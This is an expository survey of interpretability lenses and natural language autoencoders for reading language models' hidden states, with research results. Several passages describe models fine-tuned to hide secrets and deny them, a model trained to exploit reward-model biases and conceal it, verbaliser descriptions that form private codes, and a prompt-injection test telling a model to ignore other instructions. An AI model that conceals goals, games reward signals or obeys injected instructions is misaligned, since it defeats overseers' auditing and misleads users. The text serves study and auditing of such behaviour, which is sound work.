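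The reconstructor reads the text inside a fixed prompt, using only the layers up to the one under study. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that its final vector is the state of a model that has just read a description, not the state to be recovered. A trained affine map converts the first state into the second, much as a translator does for the output head.

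If V(h) is the text and R the reconstructor, both copies learn to reduce

loss = average of ‖h − R(V(h))‖²

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. Gradients can't pass through the text that the verbaliser writes, so the verbaliser learns by reinforcement. For the open models, it writes several descriptions of each hidden state and gets a higher reward for those that lead to a closer reconstruction. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gives the squared error between vectors of length 1 as 2(1 − cosine similarity), so a similarity of 0.9 leaves an error of 0.2.

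Training was unstable when it started from unmodified copies, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first have Claude Opus 4.5 summarise passages of text. They pair each summary with the hidden state at the end of its passage and fine-tune both copies on these pairs. During the reinforcement stage, a penalty keeps the verbaliser's writing close to the style of the summaries.

They score the result by the share of variance explained, which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for always guessing the average hidden state. If that guess has an error of 0.5 and the autoencoder an error of 0.15, the share is 0.7. The autoencoder's actual share was 0.3 to 0.4 after the summaries and 0.6 to 0.8 at the end of training. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes another decoder, the oracle lens, whose share is 0.31 on average. This isn't comparable with the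 autoencoder's share because it was measured on whitened hidden states, which are rescaled so that every direction varies equally. Whitening removes the advantage of describing only the directions with the most variance.

The text can miss important information even when the share is high, because directions with little variance can strongly affect the answer, as the swaps of J-space components showed. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore also tested whether readers of the text could recover facts that the hidden state probably contained. Scores rose during training on three Claude models, though sometimes only slightly. On Opus 4.6, for example, classification accuracy rose from 83% to 86%.

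### Does the decoder just reconstruct the text?

A decoder that has learned to predict the words around a hidden state might reconstruct the prompt and answer from the reconstruction, which researchers call text inversion. The decoder's answers could then be correct even if the model under study never worked them out. If the prompt is "Miles Davis plays the", a decoder that recovers the name can add from its own knowledge that he was a jazz musician.

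One control is to ask for information that does not appear in any text the decoder could recover. For PersonaQA, researchers fine-tune a model on facts about invented people and then give it only a name. In the original version of this test, LatentQA decoders did not do significantly better than chance. Karvonen and colleagues built their own version with 100 people and asked open questions, such as what a person's favourite food was. On the open models, accuracy rose from about 5% without training to about 14%. On Claude Haiku 3.5, accuracy was 35%, but decoders with less varied training did equally well there.

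These rates are low, even though the fine-tuned models answered more than 80% of open questions correctly. Some of the gap may come from the models themselves, because their accuracy fell almost to chance when they were asked about the same facts in yes-or-no questions. The facts may become available only when the model starts to write an answer, in which case a hidden state at the name wouldn't contain them.

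*Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) provides a cleaner control. It uses three models fine-tuned from the same original, each to hint at a different secret word without ever saying it, and gives all three identical text. The verbaliser, trained only on the original model, produces a different answer for each. Text inversion can't explain the differences because the text is the same, and the verbaliser can't have learned the secret words from its own training.

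Another control compares the descriptions with the text itself. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tests this on English essays by writers with nine different native languages. Qwen3-8B had to name properties such as the writer's native language, either from the essay or from descriptions of four to eight of the essay's hidden states. It did better with the descriptions for almost all of the 32 wordings of the question. If the descriptions only reconstructed the text, they would not normally be more useful than the text itself. However, the verbaliser is a fine-tuned copy of Qwen3-8B and may infer some of these properties itself.

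### Invented details

Some errors are invented details. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 read a text about Korean historical records, and the verbaliser's output included the false claim that the text mentioned the "Joseon Wangjo Sillok", a real set of Korean annals. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found such false claims at a substantial rate, which stayed about the same throughout training.

They had Claude Haiku 4.5 check individual claims against the text. Claims about the general theme were correct more often than names or quotations, and claims that recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring positions were correct more often than those that appeared once. Deleting a true claim harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but this effect was too noisy to show whether a particular claim was true. They therefore looked for repeated themes when reading the descriptions.

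All of these checks concern what the text says. Nobody can look up whether a claim about the model's intentions is true, and the patterns might not hold for such claims.

Question-answering decoders have another weakness, because the question influences what they make up. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained some of these decoders and asked one why a model had answered a request about electronic locks the way it did. Its answer was that "C4YOURSELF" was a name designed to stick in users' minds, which had nothing to do with the case. Simple wording changes shifted their test scores by up to ten percentage points. Karvonen and colleagues also report frequent wrong guesses from Activation Oracles, which have not been trained to express uncertainty.

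### Why reconstruction does not guarantee truth

The reconstruction loss can be low even when the descriptions are false, because it only requires the verbaliser and the reconstructor to agree on which description stands for which vector. In the three-word model, suppose the verbaliser always describes (2, 0) as "a recipe" and (0, 2) as "a court ruling", and the reconstructor has learned to turn those descriptions back into the original vectors. The reconstruction is then perfect even though both descriptions are false.

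Chalnev, who developed the method independently, found that the descriptions identified the right hidden state among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but simple linear probes classified the same hidden states better than the descriptions did. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) takes this as early evidence that the training produces text that identifies a hidden state without describing it.

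The post *how robust are natural language autoencoders* tested this on Qwen2.5-7B by replacing the initial summaries with deliberately bad ones, such as one saying that a baking recipe was about dogs. After training, the autoencoder reconstructed hidden states almost as well as one that had started from sensible summaries, even though 99.3% of its statements were implausible. In the autoencoder that started from sensible summaries, the share of plausible statements fell from 21% to 7.6% during training.

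This suggests that much of the sense in a description comes from the summaries and that the reconstruction loss does little to preserve it. The fall in plausibility conflicts with the steady error rate on Claude. The two results come from different models and different ways of judging statements, so it is unclear whether the problem shrinks in larger models.

*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) found the same kind of private code in artificial tasks where the true content of each hidden state was known. The reconstructor consistently came to depend on false wording. Rewarding the verbaliser for better-supported statements didn't solve this, because the score rose only through the metric counting different sentences. Training the model under study with additional linear outputs for the content that the descriptions should report did work, but that isn't possible for someone examining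 a finished model.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes by paraphrasing descriptions, shuffling their paragraphs and translating them into French. These changes made the reconstruction only slightly worse. This rules out a code that depends on exact wording, but not one like the example above, since "a recipe" still works as a code after translation.

Their editing experiments are better evidence that the words have their ordinary meaning. In one, Opus 4.6 was told in its system prompt that even numbers earned a reward, and it usually gave an even number although the user had asked for an odd one. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description, reconstructed a vector from each version, and added the difference to the model's hidden state. This made odd answers much more common, and had a larger effect than adding a random vector. The edit didn't include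 the word "odd" or any number, so the effect depended on both the reconstructor and the model treating "penalty" as a penalty. An earlier edit, which changed a rabbit to a mouse in a planned rhyme, worked about half the time.

### Finding a secret

People use these methods to learn something new about a model. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) compared several methods on models with known secrets. One group hints at a secret word, another follows an instruction encoded in Base64, and the third behaves as if it knows the user's gender. All of the models deny having a secret when asked.

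A smaller model, the auditor, receives each question, the reply and the output of one method, then guesses the secret. The figures below are for questions that ask for the secret directly. They are percentages of correct guesses, except for the encoded instruction, where the auditor has five guesses and GPT-4 gives the closest one a score out of 100.

| What the auditor receives besides the reply | Secret word | Encoded instruction | User's gender |
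|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.1 | 13.4 | 50.5 |
| Top tokens from the logit lens | 4.1 | 21.4 | 66.2 |
| Tokens with the most similar embeddings | 2.8 | 52.2 | 57.9 |
| Descriptions of SAE features | 1.4 | 26.3 | 87.0 |
| A reply that starts with "My secret is:" | 4.3 | 95.9 | 95.5 |
| The user's next message, written by the model | 7.2 | 96.8 | 97.7 |

The logit lens helps a little on all three secrets, but the methods in the last two rows do far better on two of them and need no access to hidden states.

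The embedding method skips the output head and compares the hidden state with the vectors that represent input tokens. On the encoded instruction, it scored more than twice as high as the logit lens. That test used Llama 3.3 70B, whose weights are untied, so the hidden state may represent the decoded words in a form closer to input tokens than to predictions. The two methods' scores were closer on the other two secrets, where the model was Gemma 2, which has tied weights.

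The low scores for the secret word are partly due to the questions, because a model can refuse to reveal a word without representing it in its hidden states. When the auditor was instead given replies that contained hints, it guessed the word 42% of the time from the hints alone and 84% of the time when it also had the logit lens output. As a control, the researchers applied the lens to the original model, which had no secret, and the auditor's success fell to 19%. The useful tokens therefore came from the fine-tuning, and irrelevant tokens made the auditor less accurate than it was with hints alone.

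*Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025) had already used the logit lens on a model of this type. It averaged the token probabilities at layer 32 over the model's reply, leaving out the words in the reply. The secret word often had a high probability in the middle and late layers. But such results can depend on how the model learned its secret. For an early draft, Cywiński and colleagues fine-tuned the secret-word models without ordinary conversations, and the methods that read hidden states worked unrealistically well. The figures in the table come from models trained with ten times as much unrelated chat.

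Karvonen and colleagues gave Activation Oracles the hidden states from the same direct questions. The oracles found 21% of the secret words, compared with 4% for the best other method that reads hidden states. On the encoded instruction they scored 59, compared with 52 for a technique that Karvonen and colleagues describe as based on the logit lens. That 52 matches the embedding method in the table, while the logit lens itself scored 21. On the instruction, an Activation Oracle is therefore only slightly better than the best list of tokens, and much worse than starting the model's reply for it.

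The gain on secret words suggests that the hidden states contained more than the lists of tokens showed. The oracles had been trained only on the original models, so they couldn't have learned the secrets beforehand. The comparison isn't exact, because the oracles answered without a small auditor model, and Karvonen and colleagues tested 20 secret words instead of three.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested NLAs on a harder problem. They used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained to exploit 47 supposed biases in the systems that score its answers, such as higher scores for recipes with chocolate, and to conceal this. An auditing agent had to find the common cause of the model's behavior. Agents with an NLA could find it without access to the model's training data, while agents with a sparse autoencoder could not reliably. When agents could search the pretraining documents, which described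 the biases, searching was enough and the NLA didn't help.

The descriptions also depended on the layer. An NLA trained on a layer just before the middle of the model mentioned the biases in the scoring systems, but one trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through named only individual quirks.

However, both copies in this NLA started from the fine-tuned model, so the verbaliser's weights contained information about the biases. Given a hidden state about chocolate, it could have described a bias from its weights, even if that state didn't connect chocolate to any bias. An NLA trained on the original model would avoid this problem. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* found that such an NLA explains almost as much variance on lightly fine-tuned versions as on the original, so this control should be feasible when the original model is available.

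## Which research findings change when the lens is changed?

Two lenses can give different words for the same hidden state, so a finding based on one lens may not hold with another. Researchers have repeated a few published analyses with a second lens, and the results range from a reversed correlation to no visible change.

### Prediction depth

One might expect a model to need more layers to answer harder questions. Belrose and colleagues measure this with prediction depth, the number of layers after which the model's top answer stops changing. If a six-layer model's top answers, layer by layer, are "no", "yes", "no", "yes", "yes" and "yes", the prediction depth is 4.

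They compared prediction depth with a measure of difficulty taken from training, the earliest step after which the model's top answer to a question no longer changes. Earlier work on image classifiers had found that examples a network learns late also tend to need more layers. To test this on language, they used 143 evenly spaced training snapshots of Pythia 12B and calculated the rank correlation between the two measures for each multiple-choice task. A positive correlation means that questions on which the model settled later in training also tended to take more layers.

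| Task | Tuned lens | Logit lens |
|---|---|---|
| QQP (do two questions mean the same?) | 0.59 | −0.34 |
| QNLI (does a sentence answer a question?) | 0.41 | −0.10 |
| SST-2 (is a film review positive?) | 0.56 | 0.29 |
| LogiQA (logic problems) | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| MNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| RTE (the same question, other sentences) | 0.16 | 0.35 |
| WinoGrande (which noun fills the gap?) | 0.52 | 0.54 |

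On the other four tasks, the correlation was less than 0.08 higher with the tuned lens. A researcher using only the logit lens would have concluded that the QQP questions the model learned late took fewer layers, but the tuned lens gives the opposite result.

Lens bias could cause such a reversal. Suppose the logit lens ranks "no" first on every question until layer 30. Questions the model finally answers "no" would then have a very low prediction depth, and those it answers "yes" would have a depth of about 30, however hard they are. If the model also happened to settle on its "yes" answers earlier in training, the correlation would be negative.

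This explanation fits QQP and QNLI, where every question has the same two possible answers. It also fits the small differences on tasks such as ARC and SciQ, where the options change from question to question, so a constant preference for one word matters less. But MNLI and RTE also have fixed answers, and the logit lens did better on them, so bias can't be the whole explanation.

Neither measure accounts for whether the answer is right. Pythia 12B got 53% of QNLI questions right, about what guessing would give. A low prediction depth on that task may simply mean that the model settled on a wrong answer early.

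Kongmanee (2025), in *An Attempt to Unraveling Token Prediction Refinement and Identifying Essential Layers*, measured a similar quantity in GPT-2 using only the logit lens. He gave the model three or five documents, one of which contained the answer to a question, and recorded the layer at which the correct token first reached the top rank and the layer from which it stayed there. On average, the gap between these layers was larger when the answer was in a middle document, where the model was also less accurate. He concluded that the model needs more refinement in these cases.

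The logit lens works fairly well on GPT-2, and the comparison is between prompts in the same model, so this result may well hold. But the gap would also grow if the lens were less stable on some prompts than others. Repeating the measurement with a tuned lens would help distinguish the two explanations.

### Detecting injected instructions

In a prompt injection attack, someone tries to change a model's behaviour by adding instructions to the text it reads. Belrose and colleagues tested whether the readings from successive layers reveal such an attack. They gave Pythia 12B questions from nine multiple-choice tasks, with and without an instruction to ignore all others and print a particular wrong answer.

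For each prompt, they recorded the log-probability that the lens gave to each possible answer at each layer. They passed these numbers to two standard outlier detectors, isolation forest and local outlier factor, fitted only to normal prompts. They compared the results with a baseline that uses no lens. It measures how far the middle layer's hidden state is from those of normal prompts, adjusting for how much normal states vary in each direction.

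The table shows the area under the ROC curve, with the better of the two outlier programs for each lens.

| Task | Tuned lens | Logit lens | Baseline without a lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 1.00 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| MNLI | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| QNLI | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| QQP | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| SST-2 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| MC TACO | 0.74 | 0.68 | 1.00 |
| ARC-Easy | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
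| SciQ | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.57 |

The tuned lens did better than the logit lens on most of the nine tasks, but the baseline matched or beat the tuned lens on all of them except ARC-Challenge, where the two lenses were almost equal. So for this purpose, the choice between the lenses matters less than whether to use one at all.

The size of the tuned lens's advantage also depends on the outlier detection algorithm. On QNLI, the scores were 1.00 and 0.68 with local outlier factor, but 0.99 and 0.93 with isolation forest.

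Belrose and colleagues suggest combining the approaches, because the baseline uses a full hidden state from one layer, while the lens gives a few numbers from every layer. Another control, adding a harmless message of the same length, would help show whether the programs detect the attack or just an unusual ending.

The lens-based scores were highest where the attack worked best. On BoolQ, for example, the attack reduced the model's accuracy from 67% to zero. On ARC-Easy, where detection was much less reliable, it reduced accuracy from 73% to 32%.

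### Middle layers and wrong examples

A language model can learn a task from a few examples in its prompt, but if the examples are mislabeled, it often copies the mistakes. In 2023, Halawi and colleagues used the logit lens to show that earlier layers often give more accurate answers than the final layer in such cases. They couldn't test BLOOM or GPT-Neo because the logit lens works badly on those models.

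Belrose and colleagues repeated the experiment with the tuned lens and found the same pattern on BLOOM 560M and on GPT-Neo models with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters. In one test, SICK, the model must judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. With wrong examples, accuracy peaked at about 0.40 to 0.45 in an early layer and fell to chance by the last layer.

This is fairly strong evidence that the effect is real. The tuned lens is trained to predict the final output, so it should be more likely to hide a difference between early and final answers than to create one. The accuracy measure also uses a median-based calibration, which should cancel much of a lens's constant bias toward one label.

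The size of the effect is less certain. In the experiments by Li and Janson described earlier, reading an earlier layer usually improved accuracy more with the OCA lens than with the tuned lens. Some of the extra accuracy may come from the later feedforward networks that the OCA lens keeps.

### What do early layers guess?

In early layers, the logit lens mostly shows rare tokens, while the tuned lens mostly shows very common ones. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* uses the tuned lens because of representation drift, and concludes that models start with statistical guesses and then refine them.

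The paper reports several checks of whether the tuned lens itself causes the guesses of common tokens. One compared each token's average probability in early layers with its average in the final output. The tuned lens matched the final averages, while the logit lens gave common tokens far too little probability. Another check retrained the lens with the weight of "the" in the loss reduced by a factor of 1,000. In Pythia-6.9B, "the" was still the second most frequent top guess in the early layers.

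However, a lens that ignored the hidden state and always output the model's average probabilities would pass the first check, and its top guess would always be the most common token. The lens may therefore guess common words at an early layer only because it can extract little from that layer, not because the layer itself favours them.

The second check doesn't fully rule this out either. The translator adds the same offset to every hidden state, and an offset that raises the scores of other common words may also raise the score of "the" if their directions in the unembedding matrix are similar. Gurnee and colleagues found on Claude that nearly all of the tuned lens's early advantage came from the offset. Removing the offset from the Pythia lenses would show whether this is also true of them.

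The researchers object that a fault in the training method should produce common guesses at every layer, yet such guesses dominate only the early layers. But the offset would matter less in later layers anyway, because the hidden state there contains more information about the next word.

The same problem affects one of their findings about grammar. With the tuned lens, words such as "the" become the top prediction at around layer 5 on average, while nouns and verbs do so closer to layer 20. If the lens predicts "the" at early layers for almost every text, it will be right early whenever the model's final prediction is "the". Its early success is then weak evidence of how much computation the model needed.

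Their finding about facts is harder to explain this way. When Pythia-6.9B gives a correct three-token answer, the first token becomes the top prediction at around layer 27 on average, the second at 20 and the third at 12. The researchers checked this by counting how often each layer's top prediction matched the final one, but they used the tuned lens again, so the check isn't independent of it.

A third finding does have an independent check. On multiple-choice questions, the tuned lens shows the valid options rising to the top of the ranking in the first half of the layers, and the later layers choosing among them. To test this, the researchers copied a hidden state from a sentiment question, whose answers are "positive" and "negative", into the same layer of a question with the options A to D, at the position where the model gives its answer.

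Pythia-6.9B still answered with a letter when given a state copied from an early layer, but answered "positive" or "negative" when the state came from a later layer. Its answers changed at about the layer where the tuned lens first showed all the valid options at the top. GPT-2 XL and Llama 2 7B gave similar results.

In Llama 3 8B, the lens showed the change too late. One reason was that "neutral" ranked among the lens's top tokens for the sentiment task, even though it wasn't one of the options. The copying experiment supports the idea that the model settles on a set of options before the final answer, but it doesn't test how the later layers choose between them.

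The choice of lens can also change when a model seems to recognise an image. In the dog and cat test described earlier, a researcher using only the logit lens would have concluded that the model recognised the image much later than it did.

### Do multilingual models pass through English?

Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) asked in *Do Llamas Work in English?* whether Llama 2 works in English when both the prompt and the answer are in other languages. Llama 2's training text is 89.7% English and 0.13% Chinese.

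The researchers wrote prompts with one obvious next word. The model had to translate a word after four examples, repeat a word, or fill a gap in a sentence. For the main experiments, they chose 139 Chinese words that are single tokens in Llama 2's vocabulary and have single-token English translations. At each layer, they could then compare the probabilities of the Chinese and English tokens at the end of the prompt.

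On translation and gap-filling tasks, the logit lens gave neither the English word nor the Chinese word a noticeable probability in the first half of the layers. The English word's probability then rose sharply around the middle. The Chinese word's probability grew more slowly, overtook the English word's, and jumped in the last five layers. For a prompt translating the French "fleur" into Chinese, the middle layers showed "flower" before the model answered "花".

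The pattern was similar in models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, and in Mistral-7B, a model from another developer. It also appeared in translation into German, French, Russian and Estonian. One exception was the task of repeating Chinese words, where the probability of the Chinese word rose as early as that of the English one.

Wendler and colleagues avoided the tuned lens because it is trained to predict the final word. It would therefore learn to turn an English intermediate state into the Chinese answer, removing the effect they were looking for. A tuned lens that showed "花" in the middle layers would not refute their finding.

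But the logit lens isn't neutral either, because the output head may favour English words. As a toy example, suppose the first coordinate of a hidden state represents the meaning "flower" and the second represents the language. The head gives "flower" the direction (2, −1) and "花" the direction (1, 2). A middle-layer state of (3, 0) contains the meaning but no language. The head still gives "flower" a logit of 6 and "花" a logit of 3, so "flower" has a probability of 0.95 if these are the only two tokens.

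Later layers add (0, 3) to select Chinese. The final state is (3, 3), which gives "flower" a logit of 3 and "花" a logit of 9. The lens therefore shows the English word first and the Chinese word later, although the model never selected an English word. In the example, this happens because the English token's direction lies closer to the direction for the meaning than the Chinese token's does.

Wendler and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from the geometry of the hidden states. They measure how closely a hidden state h lines up with the token directions u_w:

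token energy² = average of cos²(h, u_w) over tokens w / average of cos²(u_v, u_w) over pairs of tokens v and w

A typical token direction has a token energy of about 100%. In the 80-layer, 70-billion-parameter model, the hidden states' token energy stayed around 20% until layer 70, then rose to 30%. From layer 41 to layer 70, the lens gave English words high probability even though most of each hidden state pointed in directions that barely affect the token scores.

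They therefore suggest that the middle layers represent concepts rather than English words, but that these concepts lie closer to English tokens because the model learned mostly from English text. On this view, English is still a kind of intermediate language, but in meaning more than in vocabulary.

An equal bias toward all English tokens can't explain the result by itself, because it would raise the score of "table" as much as that of "flower". The middle layers must already contain some information about the correct meaning, and the disagreement is over whether they also represent it as an English word.

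The vocabulary is another complication, because a lens can show only a fragment of a word that has no token of its own, while the English translation may be a single token. All the Chinese words in the test were single tokens, compared with 55% of the French, 43% of the German and 13% of the Russian words. Wendler and colleagues note that the detour through English seems weaker when a language has tokens for its own words.

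In the experiments by Zahedi and colleagues described earlier, Gemma-3-4B translated English words into French. Copying the whole hidden state from a different English word usually changed the answer, but swapping the two words along either lens's directions rarely did. The model therefore seems to have translated using information that those word directions largely did not capture.

This favours the view that the model uses concepts, but the evidence is indirect. Zahedi and colleagues changed the state at the word to be translated, while Wendler and colleagues read the state at the end of the prompt. The prompt also contained English, so the experiment doesn't test whether a model uses English when translating between two other languages.

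Swaps along J-lens directions worked on the multilingual prompts in tests on Qwen 3.6 27B. But if a direction combines a meaning with a language, swapping it changes both. A better test would keep the meaning fixed and change only the part that distinguishes English from Chinese. If Llama 2 needs the English word to find the Chinese one, this change should disrupt the translation. The model in the toy example, by contrast, needs only the meaning and a signal for Chinese.

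Rereading the states with the J-lens might not settle the question either. If the J-lens is averaged mostly over English texts, a language-neutral concept will usually lead to an English word in those texts, so the J-lens may also label the concept with that word.

### Hidden reasoning in looped models

A looped model runs the same layers several times before producing each token. This gives it more computation without more parameters, and might let it reason through several steps without writing them down. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, looked for such reasoning in the looped model Huginn-3.5B.

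Huginn has two opening layers, four layers that it repeats and two closing layers. With 16 repetitions, a hidden state passes through 2 + 4 × 16 + 2 = 68 layers. Lu and colleagues read the states with the logit lens and with what they call the coda lens, which first passes a state through the two closing layers:

coda lens(h) = W_U norm(closing layers(norm(h)))

This resembles nostalgebraist's version of the logit lens that keeps the last layer. The closing layers normally receive only the output of the fourth repeated layer, so they have learned to process that state but not the others.

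They tested both lenses on arithmetic questions such as "What is (9 + 8) * 2?", telling the model to give the answer immediately. In one example, the two lenses gave very different top tokens for the same hidden states:

| Hidden state after | Logit lens | Coda lens |
|---|---|---|
| First repeated layer | "5", "3", "1", "answer", "None" | "answer", "answers", "tru", "clarification", "spa" |
| Fourth repeated layer | "inc", "unity", "friendships", "igne", "impulse" | "6", "5", "1", "7", "2" |

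Across 100 questions, nearly all of the coda lens's top five tokens after the fourth layer could start a number, but almost none of the logit lens's could. After the first two layers, the logit lens often showed numbers and the coda lens almost never did. Someone using only the logit lens might conclude that the model stopped working with numbers each time it reached the fourth layer.

The fourth layer's output goes both to the closing layers and back to the first repeated layer. Lu and colleagues suggest that this may require it to have a different form from the other layers' outputs. Whatever the cause, a lens that works on one layer of a loop can fail on the next.

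The main question was whether intermediate results appear before final ones. If the model works through 2 × 3 + 1 step by step, "6" should rise before "7". Lu and colleagues tested this on 67 questions that the model answered correctly. In each question, the intermediate and final results were different single digits. They used the logit lens after the third layer and the coda lens after the fourth, where the readings agreed best with the final prediction.

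With both lenses, the two results rose quickly together, and the final result generally ranked higher. They changed places at around the sixth repetition in most examples, which might mean the model was reconsidering its answer. But Lu and colleagues found no clear sequence from intermediate to final result, even in readings from the other repeated layers.

The two lenses give different readings of individual states but support the same conclusion. However, choosing the layers that best predict the output may favour the final result, for the same reason that a tuned lens can hide an intermediate concept. The control was also weak, because Lu and colleagues compared the ranks with that of "the", and any digit is likely to rank above "the" in an arithmetic problem. Comparing them with the rank of an unrelated digit would better test whether the model had worked out the intermediate result.

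Other evidence comes from accuracy, which can be measured without a lens. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, Huginn answered 3.1% correctly with four repetitions and 4.9% with 32, and using more than 32 didn't help. When it wrote out its reasoning, it scored 24.9% with 64 repetitions under the same strict marking. Any hidden reasoning was therefore much less useful than written reasoning.

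Averaging over layers could hide the kind of disagreement that Lu and colleagues found. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) studies CODI, a model that reasons in a series of hidden states before it answers. The study measures the probability that the logit lens gives to the correct intermediate value at each position, averaged over all layers. A low average could mean either that the value is absent or that only a few layers represent it in a form the output head can read.

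### A comparison that barely depended on the lens

*Surrogate Fidelity* compares different models with each other instead of following one prediction through its layers. For yes-or-no questions, it uses the log-odds of the answers "true" and "false", which is the difference between their logits:

log-odds = z · (u_true − u_false)

Here z is the normalised hidden state. The researchers removed one sentence at a time from the prompt and measured how much the log-odds changed. They compared these changes across models using r², the squared correlation, which is 1 if one model's changes predict the other's perfectly.

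When the logit lens was applied to every layer of five Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 models on 500 questions, average agreement between the models (r²) stayed below about 0.08 over roughly the first 55% of the layers. It rose sharply between 55% and 70% of the way through and reached about 0.40 at the end. But the models agreed well throughout most of their depth on how much removing a sentence changed the hidden state as a whole, with an r² of about 0.65 to 0.85.

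The low agreement in the early layers could have been an error of the logit lens, since the head may misread each model's early layers differently. The small tuned-lens check mentioned earlier found no sign of a significant effect, which is some reassurance.

Some lens errors also don't affect this measure. A constant error cancels out, as it does whenever two prompts are compared at the same layer, and an error that doubles all the changes leaves r² the same. But a constant error can alter prediction depth considerably, because it can change which answer ranks first.

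Rotation, however, can hide a change that the models share, because the lens may then read the wrong direction. The tuned lens can correct for rotation, so the check is still necessary. When the researchers replaced the true-or-false direction with random directions, r² was only about 0.11 at the end, so the late agreement of 0.40 is mostly specific to the answers.
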